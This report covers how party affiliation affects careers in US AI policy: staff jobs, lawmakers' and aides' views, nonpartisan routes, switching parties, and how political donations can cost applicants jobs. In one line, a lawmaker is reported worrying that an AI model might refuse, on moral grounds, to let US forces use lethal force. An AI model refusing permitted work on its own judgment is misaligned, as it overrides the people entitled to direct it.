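# Party Affiliation and Bipartisan Framing in US AI Policy Careers

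## How party came to matter in AI policy work

People who work on AI policy in Washington write, advise on and carry out the federal government's rules for artificial intelligence. Some draft bills for members of Congress, some run programs in federal agencies, and others work at think tanks, which publish policy research and brief officials on it. Many came to the field through AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including catastrophic misuse and loss of human control. Many others came through privacy, labor, defense or trade.

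Party affects where people in AI policy can work. Employers in Congress and at senior levels of the executive branch hire by party, and people who have worked for one side seldom find a job with the other. For a few years AI was a partial exception to Washington's usual party divisions, so it was hard to predict an aide's views on AI from their party. That has become much easier since 2025.

A bipartisan bill has backing from members of both parties. "Nonpartisan" describes a job whose rules bar ties to either party, or an institution that says it has no such ties.

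### The jobs, and how far each depends on party

Every member of Congress has a personal office, whose staff handle letters from voters, the press, and many policy subjects, which may include AI. Committees have their own staff, who work only on the subjects the committee covers and do more of the drafting. The majority, the party with more seats in that chamber, hires one staff for each committee, and the minority hires another. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority, decides which bills get a hearing. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from a career-advice group that wants more people working on AI risk, rates committee jobs as more influential on AI than personal-office jobs, and harder to get. It describes a common route as starting with a member who is active on AI and moving to a committee later.

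The guide describes both kinds of job as "pretty much always partisan." Members want aides who will keep confidences and help them win the next argument, so a record with the other party counts against an applicant, even though no law requires aides to join a party. Majority staff get more done, but an election can put minority staff in the majority.

Congress also has research bodies that serve both parties, such as the Congressional Research Service and the Congressional Budget Office. Their jobs are the most clearly nonpartisan on Capitol Hill, but there are fewer of them than there once were. Noveck (2025) testified to the House that such bodies had lost 45 percent of their in-house expertise since the mid-1970s, and that committee staffs were roughly 40 percent smaller than in 1980. Openings are scarce, but an aide who understands AI has few colleagues to compete with for a member's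 attention.

In the executive branch, party matters more for political appointees than for civil servants. The White House chooses the appointees, who shape an agency's direction and usually leave when the presidency changes party. 80,000 Hours says these jobs almost always require affiliation with the president's party. Civil servants are career employees who are meant to stay whichever party governs, and they mostly carry out policy set by others. For example, appointees at the Commerce Department direct career staff at two bodies that are very important for AI. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The other is the bureau that administers export controls, the federal limits on selling goods abroad. For AI, these mainly restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

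The guide advises against starting in a junior civil service post because promotion to an influential one takes so long. This advice suits people who want to affect AI policy soon. Someone who cares more about staying out of party politics could choose the civil service despite the slow promotion.

The importance of party varies most among think-tank researchers, because some institutes lean left, some lean right, and some describe themselves as nonpartisan. Junior researchers can publish and meet officials who might later hire them. Government contractors such as RAND, a large research organization that does much of its work for federal agencies, also hire people whose party has just lost power.

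80,000 Hours is recruiting for these careers, which is a reason to read its enthusiasm with some care. But it has no motive to exaggerate how partisan the jobs are, since it lists their partisanship as a drawback. It also warns that people who tie AI safety to one ideological camp harm more than their own careers, because they make the issue easier for the other camp to dismiss.

### From shared ground to party issue

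That warning would have sounded a little theoretical in 2023, when Republicans and Democrats were working on AI proposals together. Rep. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that Nancy Pelosi had described AI to him around that time as the most important issue Congress would face. In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024) announced a House task force on AI with twelve members from each party. Two Californians led it, Republican Jay Obernolte as chair and Democrat Ted Lieu as co-chair.

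Even then, the two parties' leaders gave somewhat different reasons for it. Johnson, a Republican, talked about keeping the country's competitive edge and protecting national security, and said Congress should "carefully consider" what guardrails AI might need. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, talked about ordinary Americans sharing in the benefits and said that "certain guardrails must be put in place." Both statements could appear in the same press release because Congress had not yet been asked to vote on specific guardrails.

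The task force delivered its 253-page report, with 85 recommendations, on December 17, 2024. Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, told NOTUS that all 24 members had put their names to the recommendations. In the accompanying press release from Hakeem Jeffries's office, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), Lieu called the report "only the first step."

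The agreement between the parties in this period, which Beyer remembers with nostalgia, was about studying AI. An AI staffer in 2024 could talk to both sides, but the two sides were not passing laws. According to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024), a year of high-level forums and proposals had already failed to get legislation moving when the task force began.

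Meanwhile, a separate fight had started over President Biden's sweeping executive order on AI, signed in October 2023. It addressed threats to civil rights, privacy and national security, and sought to promote innovation and competition. A president can issue an executive order to federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it. Donald Trump promised in December 2023 to repeal Biden's order, and in its July 2024 platform the Republican Party accused the order of hindering innovation and imposing "radical leftwing ideas" on the technology.

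Shortly after Trump won the November 2024 election, TIME asked several people who work on AI policy how much of the order was partisan. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, thought some of it was "very bipartisan" and some, namely the sections on racial discrimination and inequality, was "more specifically Democrat-flavored." Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology-focused think tank, expected Trump to keep or even expand the core national security provisions, and said most Republicans supported the AI Safety Institute. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the new administration would almost certainly see the institute as an obstacle to innovation.

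Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including the parts that had support in both parties, although the institute survived under its new name. Someone who had spent 2024 working on the less controversial provisions had reason to feel unlucky. The order's association with one party did more to decide its fate than the contents of any section, which is an uncomfortable lesson for people with careers in AI policy.

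TIME's reporting shows that Republicans disagreed about AI risk. J.D. Vance, then the incoming vice president, saw industry warnings about it as a ploy for rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents." Elon Musk, a major donor to Trump, had worried for years that AI might threaten humanity's existence. Hammond, who had advised on AI for Project 2025, a conservative policy agenda led by the Heritage Foundation, recalled a clear focus among its advisers on catastrophic risks from AI.

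The policy that followed was closer to Vance's view. In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year limit on state AI regulation into a budget bill. This was a form of preemption, in which a federal law or order blocks states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99–1. The White House then published an AI Action Plan that, as Government Technology described it, could make states choose between enforcing their own AI rules and keeping federal money. In December 2025 Trump signed an order aimed directly at state AI laws. The follow-through was patchy, with three steps due on March 11, 2026 still missing in late April, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

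By then the White House wanted Congress to act. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) described a March roadmap for a federal framework that would override state laws while keeping some safeguards, and judged it unlikely to succeed. In June Trump issued another order, which added some oversight of AI companies. "Hands-off" therefore fairly describes the general direction of policy since January 2025, but it no longer describes every action.

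### Where members of Congress stand

The best available count of members' views on AI comes from Anusha Mathur, an editor at NOTUS, who built a database in mid-2026 of public statements and AI bills from as many members of Congress as possible. Mathur classified each member as generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed. A member who sponsored a bill for more safeguards, such as one to preserve state AI rules, likely counted as critical, and one who called for deregulation to advance AI likely counted as positive. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 representatives and senators, a little under half of Congress, though the published party breakdown (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) adds up to 255. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right, interviewed the ten who agreed to talk, took written statements from 38 more, and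 adjusted the list.

Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and under 15 percent were critical. Among the Democrats, nearly 60 percent were critical and under 15 percent were positive.

The Republicans who answered expect AI to raise living standards, think early rules would freeze a technology nobody yet understands well, and do not want the United States to lose its lead to China. "The less government is involved in this, the better," wrote Rep. Tom McClintock of California. But none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation. Democrats focused on harm to workers who may lose jobs, households near data centers, and children getting dangerous advice from chatbots. Most of them said guardrails should protect consumers and need not hold companies back. Some shared the Republicans' worry about China.

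Mathur rightly calls the sorting "inherently subjective." The categories also combine views on building AI infrastructure with views on regulating AI. Sen. Mike Lee of Utah likely counted as positive because of an article in favor of faster permits for AI infrastructure, but a member could want more power plants and also want the government to test dangerous models. The tally doesn't separate out views on catastrophic risk, which an AI safety specialist would most want to know before applying to an office.

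Before the emails went out, the tally had a dozen more Democrats in the critical column. Their communications staff called, wrote and texted to say that "critical" was too simple, and Mathur moved them to "mixed." Rep. Dave Min of California had warned at a roundtable that AI might leave "a revolution on our hands," then sent a statement that opened with AI's "tremendous innovation." Only one Republican office asked for a change, to have its boss listed as very positive. If those dozen Democrats were still counted as critical, the critical share of Democrats would be nearly 70 percent, about level with the Republicans' positive share. The final tally may therefore understate how worried Democrats are, or it may correctly record that many of them do not want to run as opponents of AI. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed to AI money in the election as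 one reason for caution.

For someone choosing an office, the members classed as mixed matter as much as those at either end. They make up more than a quarter of the Democrats and more than 15 percent of the Republicans. Including the members who break with their party, each side has a fair number of offices where the party label would not settle a newcomer's views on AI in advance.

Republicans and Democrats have also continued to discuss AI together. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes an April roundtable where members of both parties shared their fears, which often differed. A Virginia Democrat worried about federal workers entering sensitive data into chatbots, and a Virginia Republican worried that a model might refuse, on moral grounds, to let US forces use lethal force.

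The tally also predates September 2026, when public alarm about AI rose sharply and Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) also found lawmakers more willing to regulate. But ten days after Solender's report, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) described lawmakers with little common ground on what to do. At the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the November midterms concerned electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026). A new tally might show fewer Republicans in the positive column, but it would probably still show a difference between the parties.

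### What aides and local officials think

Members set an office's position, but aides do most of the daily work, and the little evidence on aides' views suggests a smaller gap between the parties. The most quoted figure comes from Capitol Pulse, a poll by CNCT, a networking platform for political staffers. *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs*, published by HillFaith, a Christian website for Hill staff, reported that 57 percent of responding aides wanted a "reasonable combination" of federal and state AI rules. The share was almost the same among Republican aides (57.5 percent) and Democratic aides (57 percent). Only 37 percent of respondents wanted federal rules alone, the position Trump was pushing.

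If that result is right, most Republican aides disagreed with their own president on preemption, but there are reasons for caution. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which relayed the finding in February, puts the number of aides on Capitol Hill at 12,000, but neither account reports how many of them answered or how CNCT reached them. And if the answer itself included the word "reasonable", that wording will have drawn people to it.

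Another Capitol Pulse question, which is undated, was about who should regulate AI. HillFaith's *Congressional Aides Nearly Unanimous Feds Should Regulate AI* reports that 96 percent of Democratic aides and 77 percent of Republican aides chose government, and the rest chose private industry. The headline total of 86 percent is a plain average of the two party figures. The figures for aides over 30 and aides under 30 were both higher than that, which suggests that more Democrats than Republicans answered, so the party figures are safer to use than the total.

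Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), a better-documented poll, surveyed 85 senior staffers, 41 working for Democrats and 44 for Republicans. Among the Republican aides, 38 percent thought Congress was likely to pass preemption of state AI rules in 2026, compared with 11 percent of the Democratic aides. One aide's answer changes a party's result by more than two percentage points. In April 2026, 18 percent of Republican and 5 percent of Democratic aides thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Both polls measured what aides expected, which may differ from what they wanted.

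| Poll of aides | Question | Republican aides | Democratic aides | Stated sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol Pulse, reported by early 2026 | Want a mix of federal and state AI rules | 57.5% | 57% | none |
| Capitol Pulse, undated | Government should regulate AI | 77% | 96% | none |
| Punchbowl News, November 2025 | Preemption likely to pass in 2026 | 38% | 11% | 85 |
| Punchbowl News, April 2026 | Federal AI framework likely to pass this Congress | 18% | 5% | none |

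An applicant can use the polls of aides to gauge the views of future colleagues, but the NOTUS tally is a better guide to the work, because aides write in support of the member's position whatever they privately prefer. A Republican staffer who favors state AI laws may have plenty of like-minded colleagues and still spend the year drafting preemption language.

Outside Washington, the two parties were once converging on AI regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected county, city and township officials from spring 2022 and spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, with just over 500 responses each. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. The surveys are now dated,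 and none of these officials served in a state legislature or in Congress. But the results show that Republican officeholders were not bound to take the position most congressional Republicans held in mid-2026.

Voters seem not to have followed Congress either. The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that majorities in both parties supported five regulatory proposals then before Congress, even after respondents considered the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

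The survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues also bears on how to talk to people in the other party. Republican and Democratic officials gave similar answers about most of the expected harms and benefits of AI, but they disagreed much more about what government should do.

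## Choosing a party, or a job that does not require one

People usually have a kind of job in mind before they think about party, and the job largely determines whether they need to choose one. Congressional aides and political appointees nearly always need a party affiliation, but most other people in government don't.

Many White House jobs do not require a party affiliation. According to 80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape*, political appointees fill only about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 jobs in the Executive Office of the President, and about 4,000 in the executive branch as a whole, which employs some three million people. A career analyst at the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, could work on how the government buys and uses AI under presidents of both parties.

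Applicants whose target job requires a party affiliation should start with their existing views on taxes, immigration, abortion and other issues Congress debates, since few entry-level jobs are about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Congressional staffing* lists having to work on policies one disagrees with among the job's drawbacks, and suggests choosing a party and a member of Congress whose ideology one roughly shares.

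A good test of how strong those views are is whether someone would resign if their boss switched parties. When Rep. Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey left the Democrats for the Republicans in 2019, nearly all of his Washington staff resigned. Countable's *House Democrat Plans to Switch to Republican Party* quotes their statement, in which they wrote that the move did not fit "the values we brought to this job." Someone who would have resigned with them, or over a switch in the other direction, already has a party and should work for it, while someone who would have stayed in both cases still has a choice to make.

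### What the Republican and Democratic routes offer

A Republican record opens political appointments until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. A Republican who understands AI can aim for jobs directing CAISI or the chip controls, which no Democrat is likely to get before then. In Congress, Republican offices need help with the subjects that Sen. Alan Armstrong of Oklahoma listed for NOTUS, such as power generation, transmission lines and data centers. An aide who thinks early rules would do more harm than good, or that the greatest danger is China getting ahead, will agree with most Republican members. Someone with a Republican record loses access to Democratic offices and to appointments in the next Democratic administration.

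A Democratic record has the opposite effect on appointments. It makes it easier to get a job in the offices most interested in new safeguards, but those offices are interested in many kinds of safeguards. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that Democrats could object to AI on behalf of organized labor, because of the climate, or because large technology companies have aligned themselves with Trump. An aide who came to Congress to work on loss of control of AI could spend most of a year on electricity bills and chatbots for children. These offices would better suit someone who considers those harms more pressing.

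The majority party has better access in Congress, but the majority can change every two years, so this access is a poor basis for choosing a party when the choice may last a career.

There seems to be no published count of AI specialists by party, so it is harder to establish which party has fewer. Republicans probably have fewer people from AI safety, but this is very uncertain. The field drew many of its early staff from universities, technology companies and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and conservatives are scarce in all three. A shortage helps an applicant only if employers want the missing skill. A Republican member who wants faster permits for data centers may be glad to have an aide who understands chips but have no use for one who wants to license AI models.

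Party makes little difference to whether congressional aides become lobbyists, the usual next step after Congress. Hetrick (2023), in *Republican staffers more likely to pass through the revolving door*, counted 415 former partisan aides, 225 Republicans and 190 Democrats, who registered as lobbyists or foreign agents in roughly the first eight months of 2023. The figures aren't adjusted for how many aides each party employed, and the gap is too small to affect anyone's choice of party.

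### Counting the offices that fit

NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* allows a rough count of the offices where an aide would agree with the boss about AI. NOTUS classified 118 Republicans, and under 15 percent of them were critical of AI. A Republican aide who wants to draft strict rules for AI companies would therefore fit in fewer than 18 of those 118 offices.

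A Democratic aide who favors light regulation is in much the same position. Under 15 percent of the 134 Democrats were positive about AI, so at most 20 offices fit. Each of these aides would have about 80 matching offices in the other party.

| Member's view of AI | Republican offices (of 118) | Democratic offices (of 134) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 17 or fewer | about 80 |
| Mixed | 18 or more | 34 or more |
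| Positive | about 80 | 20 or fewer |

These numbers matter less for an aide's first job, which requires only one office, than for the second. If the member retires or loses, the Republican who wants strict rules has at most 16 other offices to try, and most of them will have no opening. *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress* (McCrain 2020) argues that aides avoid members in competitive seats for this reason, and that better-qualified aides end up with members whose seats are safe. A newcomer may therefore find it easier to get hired by a member in a close race, but could be looking for work again within two years.

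The count covers a little under half of Congress, so the true totals could be about twice as high if the other members divide the same way. But a member who has said nothing in public about AI probably has little AI work for an aide. The count also weights every office equally, but one critic on the Senate Commerce Committee, which has been particularly active on AI bills, could do more for strict rules than several critics without a relevant committee seat.

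The labels also only loosely indicate what an aide would draft. In mid-2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill that would set some national safety guidelines and stop states from regulating AI developers. Either sponsor might suit either of these aides, depending on which half of the bill they cared about. Applicants can use the count to judge how much searching they face, then read the member's own bills.

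### Jobs that do not require a party

The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions and writes reports for them, the Government Accountability Office audits federal programs, and the Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost. *Takeaways on US policy careers (part 1)* lists all three of these congressional research bodies as ways to work on legislation without working for a member. They also take interns, according to *Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy*, so a student can try one before committing to a party.

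An AI specialist at the Congressional Research Service might explain the same bill to its sponsor and its main opponent in the same week. Few jobs in Washington let a person advise so many members of Congress, but the analyst can't argue for an outcome. Staff at the Government Accountability Office have somewhat more room, since the office recommends changes to agencies, but they can't campaign for a bill either. People who came to Washington to fight for or against strict AI rules may find these limits hard to bear.

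The civil service offers more direct work on AI, for example at CAISI or the Commerce Department's export bureau. The law requires agencies to hire career staff on merit, whatever their politics. But agencies differ in culture. 80,000 Hours notes that many people see the State Department as left-leaning and the Department of Homeland Security as conservative. It also reports that some analysts think recent Trump administration policies bring political vetting into civil service hiring. Supporters of closer presidential control reply that voters elect a president to direct the agencies, and that career staff who resist are overruling the voters. Hiring may not match the formal rule, so applicants should ask current employees how it works now.

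Working for a research contractor such as RAND is a third option, and not only for people waiting for their party to return to power. 80,000 Hours describes people moving between contractors and government throughout their careers. Contractors can study AI in more depth than most congressional aides have time for. But the agencies that pay for the studies choose many of the questions and can ignore the findings.

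The main argument for choosing a party anyway is faster career advancement. 80,000 Hours estimates that a strong performer in Congress can go from intern to an influential policy job in two or three years. This is a weaker reason for people who expect AI policy to take decades, because their careers will also span more elections.

### Changing parties later

The best-known advice on switching parties comes from a 2014 careers column in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. *How and When to Switch Political Parties* describes Washington as generally a place to "pick your party and stay with it." According to the column, an aide can switch once but can't switch back. Internships are a common exception, particularly with a member from the intern's home state, because other offices understand that a student may have taken the only offer available.

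In Roll Call's *Leaping Across the Aisle* (2013), the columnist had already advised a junior Republican aide who no longer shared the party's values. The column recommends finding someone in the other party to confide in, who can then arrange informal meetings with possible employers. The aide should work out whether a moderate or a more committed partisan would make a better boss, and tell the current boss before leaving. The columnist thought a defector might even attract extra interest. Switching was "not very common," but the columnist knew of a number of offices with someone who had done it.

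Roll Call's *How and When to Switch Political Parties, Part 2* describes several cases where experience with both parties can help. A new member of Congress may keep some of a predecessor's staff, especially those who help local residents. Expertise in a subject that isn't strongly partisan can appeal to both parties, as can deep knowledge of one recurring bill. Some subjects, such as farm policy, divide members by region more than by party.

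AI would have fit the exception for less partisan subjects quite well in 2024. It fits less well now, though parts of it may still qualify. Both parties need aides who know the AI provisions of the annual defense bill. Data centers could become a regional subject, since NOTUS found that Republican and Democratic voters both mostly oppose having them nearby. An aide who has spent three years drafting or fighting preemption language will have a harder time persuading the other side.

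All of this is advice from experience, and the columns are more than a decade old. 80,000 Hours still calls switching rare, without giving a number. There seems to be no published research on how often aides switch parties. *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Montgomery and Nyhan, 2021) used employment records that follow House aides over time, and records like these could show who moved between Republican and Democratic offices. A low rate wouldn't prove that switching is hard, because most aides may never want to switch. An aide thinking of switching needs to know how many of those who tried found a job, but employment records leave out people who applied and failed.

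*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* treats early choices as less risky. It says that a partisan internship or a student political group can link someone to a party, but that these signals fade and many policy employers care little about them. This is consistent with Roll Call's advice if longer records count for more, since a 23-year-old can easily explain a summer with the wrong party, while five years of working for it would be harder to explain.

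### Joining a party one disagrees with

Some people care far more about AI than about anything else the parties fight over. They may be tempted to join whichever party offers more influence, even if they usually vote for the other one.

There is a reasonable case for doing so. Both parties are broad coalitions, and no aide agrees with all of a party's positions. The member of Congress makes the final decisions and gets better advice from an aide who understands AI. Mixed motives are also normal among aides. McCrain found evidence that they plan their careers with later lobbying pay in mind, and wanting to prevent a catastrophe is no worse a motive. If everyone who worries about AI risk joined the same party, the other party would make its decisions without hearing from them.

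The case against begins with how much aides do. Sen. Ted Kennedy estimated that staff did 95 percent of the detailed work of drafting and negotiating bills. Montgomery and Nyhan conclude that aides appear to have substantial effects of their own on how productive members are and which policies they favor. LegBranch's *Convincing evidence that congressional staff do, in fact, matter* describes one way this could happen, in which senior aides take their skills and connections with them when they change offices. This influence makes the job attractive to someone with a cause, but it is also why members need to trust the people they hire. Voters elected the member, so an aide who quietly steers the office toward different goals is using power that nobody meant to give them.

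The aide's work also helps the rest of the party's program, and good work on AI doesn't cancel that out. An aide who supports abortion rights may have to write letters defending restrictions in a Republican office, and one who opposes abortion may have to defend access in a Democratic office. If colleagues discover that an aide joined under false pretenses, they will be slower to trust the next applicant who mentions AI safety.

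Most of these objections are to concealment, so they are much weaker when the aide is candid. An applicant could tell the chief of staff, "AI is the issue I care about most, I'm moderate on the rest, and I think your boss is right about chip exports." Many offices could accept that, and the others would have been a bad fit. Someone who would need to hide their views on most of what the office does should take a nonpartisan job instead, even if it means less influence.

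### Signs of a wrong choice

Wanting to leave Congress is weak evidence that an aide chose the wrong party, because so many aides want to leave. Timothy LaPira, who wrote a report on congressional staffing with Alexander Furnas, was struck by how many had already decided to go, according to Roll Call's *Will COVID-19 close the revolving door?* (2020). Their staffing report attributes much of the turnover to low pay.

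Brant (2024), in *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, reached a different conclusion about pay. Brant surveyed congressional aides in 2018 about whether they intended to leave, then checked twelve months later who had gone. Salary did not significantly predict intention or departure, perhaps because people who take these jobs already know the pay is poor. The effect of polarization on aides' job satisfaction predicted both. Aides who were unhappy with their coworkers were also more likely to say they meant to leave.

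Brant did not measure whether aides were in the wrong party, and someone in the right one can be just as tired of the fighting. *Takeaways on US policy careers (part 1)* quotes a staffer who blames burnout on seeing work fail, sometimes at the last moment, because of partisan politics. How an aide feels when the office wins or loses is a more telling sign than fatigue. An aide who is privately relieved when the boss's AI bill fails probably has the wrong boss. If the same aide can't think of another member of the party they would like to work for, the problem is probably the party.

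Some of the unhappy aides in Brant's study stayed anyway, and Brant suggests they may have been "quiet quitting," or doing the job without much commitment. This may be the worst result for someone who chose a party to influence AI policy, since they have the party label without the influence. Admitting the mistake does less damage in the first year or two, when the record is short and the one permitted switch is still available.

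A nonpartisan analyst who keeps trying to slip recommendations into neutral reports, or a civil servant who dreads every change of president, may be better off choosing a party.

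## Donations, public posts and past employers

A congressional office can easily find an applicant's political donations, online posts and earlier jobs, and may use them to judge whether the applicant would be loyal to the member. The Presidential Personnel Office, the White House team that vets political appointees, looks at the same things on the president's behalf.

### What donation records show

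A House or Senate campaign must publicly list anyone who gives it more than $200 in total over an election cycle. Each entry shows the donor's name, mailing address, employer and occupation, according to *Individual contributions*, guidance from the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Anyone can search the FEC database by name, employer, city, date or amount.

The $200 threshold protects fewer small donors than it seems to, because most of them give through online platforms, mainly ActBlue for Democrats and WinRed for Republicans. The law treats these platforms as conduits for other people's money, and a conduit must report every gift, however small. ActBlue confirms that it does so for all federal donations. A donor who gives $3 online therefore goes on the public record, while one who hands a member of Congress a $175 check can stay off it, a comparison made in a lawsuit against the rule,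 the *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2024). The complaint adds that changing the rule was the FEC's top recommendation to the Congress elected in 2022.

The rule still stands. In March 2026 an appeals court affirmed the dismissal of another challenge because the donor had not shown a real injury (Baker, 2026, *Appeals court affirms dismissal of McDonald v. FEC (25-10830)*). The court did not decide whether the rule is constitutional.

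According to the FEC's *Individual contributions to federal candidates and committees* (2020), some campaigns choose to list every donor, so even a small donation may become public. According to the same document, individuals who work for the government under a personal contract, as some technical advisers do, may not give to federal candidates or parties, although their spouses may.

### What a donation may cost

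The most detailed advice on donations is *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), which Zach Stein-Perlman reposted for an acquaintance. Its author, a technical specialist, consulted about seven people in policy and wrote mainly for AI researchers who might later work in government.

According to the author, how much a past donation hurts a candidate depends mostly on the job, and it hurts political appointees most. One person reportedly lost a fairly important appointment over a $25 gift made to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The author had heard no such story about the civil service, where screening people by their donations is illegal, but thought the Trump administration might sometimes do it anyway. The author estimates that having given Democrats more than $10,000 currently makes it about 20 percent harder to become a civil servant. Donations seem to matter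 more for leadership jobs and little for technical ones. Some congressional offices and think tanks also consider them.

A donation to a Republican could count against someone who wants an appointment from a Democratic president, but the author gives no example of this and considers Republican candidates the safer choice for donors. This view may partly reflect who was in office when the author asked around. Donating to some Republicans is also risky, because Trump's team dislikes donations to Republicans who have opposed him.

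Most of this evidence is second-hand. In an earlier post, *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, Daniel Filan warned that people had ruled themselves out of AI policy jobs by donating less than $10, and described the basis for this as "thing people have told me that seems right." Both writers may have heard some of the same stories.

The best-documented case comes from space policy. Trump chose the billionaire Jared Isaacman to run NASA, then withdrew the nomination in May 2025. White House officials pointed to Isaacman's donations of more than $322,000 to Democrats since 2010, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump’s decision to yank NASA nominee*. Some Republican congressional staffers and industry insiders told the Examiner that tension between Trump's advisers and Elon Musk, who had backed Isaacman, also contributed. Isaacman too blamed his ties to Musk,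 and said the donations had been public all along, according to Flying's *Isaacman Blames Withdrawal of NASA Chief Nomination on Retribution*.

Trump nominated Isaacman again later that year, when he and Musk were on better terms, as CBS News' *Trump re-nominates billionaire Jared Isaacman to run NASA after previously sidelining him* reported. The Senate confirmed him 67 to 30. Isaacman's past donations had not changed, so they were probably not decisive by themselves. But they gave the White House a reason it could give publicly, and a less famous applicant might not have got a second chance.

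Some people who care about AI safety think the worry that political donations will hurt job prospects is overblown. "Nobody cares," Marcus Abramovitch wrote in a reply to Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), an appeal on behalf of a New York legislator running for Congress. He argued that employers don't look up donations and that J.D. Vance became vice president after suggesting Trump might be "America's Hitler." Another commenter called this irresponsible advice for anyone seriously considering government, and had heard from current government employees that the administration does check. Abramovitch conceded a little but still thought that people overestimate their chances of ever moving into government. That seems right about most AI researchers. The Vance example is less convincing, because Vance was a senator and could offer Trump more than most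 job applicants can.

Replies to the original posting of *Considerations around career costs of political donations* suggested that if enough people donated to candidates of both parties because of AI, employers might see these donations as a sign of concern about AI, with little to do with party. Another commenter doubted that such donations would ever be common enough to change how employers react.

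The author doesn't want everyone to stop donating, because that would leave politicians who champion AI safety with little help against hostile super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The advice to hold back is mainly for people who are seriously considering policy careers or would be unusually good candidates for jobs in a Republican administration.

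### One donor's options

Suppose an AI researcher wants to support a Democratic House candidate who has good ideas about testing AI models. The researcher has never donated before and might later want a Republican president to appoint them to a job at the Commerce Department.

The post that Stein-Perlman shared includes a quiz for people in this position. It adds points for factors such as a security clearance or an understanding of Republican culture, and subtracts points for factors such as gifts to Democrats. The author advises anyone who scores 11 or more to give nothing to Democrats. The author admits that a points system is "kind of silly," but it allows a rough comparison of the researcher's options. The table also includes a gift to Kamala Harris, to show how much the recipient matters.

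| Gift | On the public record? | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| $25 to the candidate through ActBlue | Yes | 2 |
| $150 to the candidate by check, with no other gifts that cycle | Usually not | 2, if it comes to light |
| $3,500 to the candidate | Yes | 3 |
| $3,500 to Kamala Harris in 2024 | Yes | 5 |
| $3,500 to a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy | Not required by law | 0 |

The $25 gift loses two-thirds as many points as the $3,500 gift, for less than one percent of the money. Stein-Perlman similarly advises people who might work in a Republican administration and are thinking of giving Democrats less than $1,000 to consider giving either nothing or more than $1,000. The $150 check is more private, but an interviewer could still ask about it.

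In the quiz, the timing of a gift counts as much as its size but less than who received it. One of the points is for having given to Democrats in the last four years, so a $3,500 gift in December 2026 would still count three points against the donor when the next president takes office in January 2029. That would fall to two points at the end of 2030, but the gift would remain in the public record indefinitely.

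A gift to an advocacy nonprofit would be the most private alternative. Some of these groups may do limited campaigning, but they can't give money to candidates, and the author thinks they are usually less than a fifth as effective at helping a particular candidate. The author thinks offsetting the original donation would take about five times as much to a Republican, or $17,500 here, plus a good story about a change of heart. The researcher's spouse could give instead, but only with their own money, because the law forbids giving in another person's name. A spouse's donations can also count against applicants for the most closely vetted jobs.

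If the researcher already writes about policy and knows Republican officials, an appointment is a real prospect, and the donation probably isn't worth the risk. If an appointment is only a vague hope, they should probably give the $3,500. The author argues that good government jobs rarely go to people who haven't first spent six months to a year establishing themselves in policy circles. A researcher who isn't willing to do that is unlikely to get an appointment, and so has little reason to hold back the donation.

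The author also thinks that public ties to effective altruism or AI safety may now be a bigger barrier to government work than party affiliation, and that this was already true under Biden. Six months after the post appeared, a candidate for one of the government's most important AI jobs ran into trouble over a past employer.

### Collin Burns and the top job at CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, its center for testing AI models. Within days the department replaced Burns with Chris Fall.

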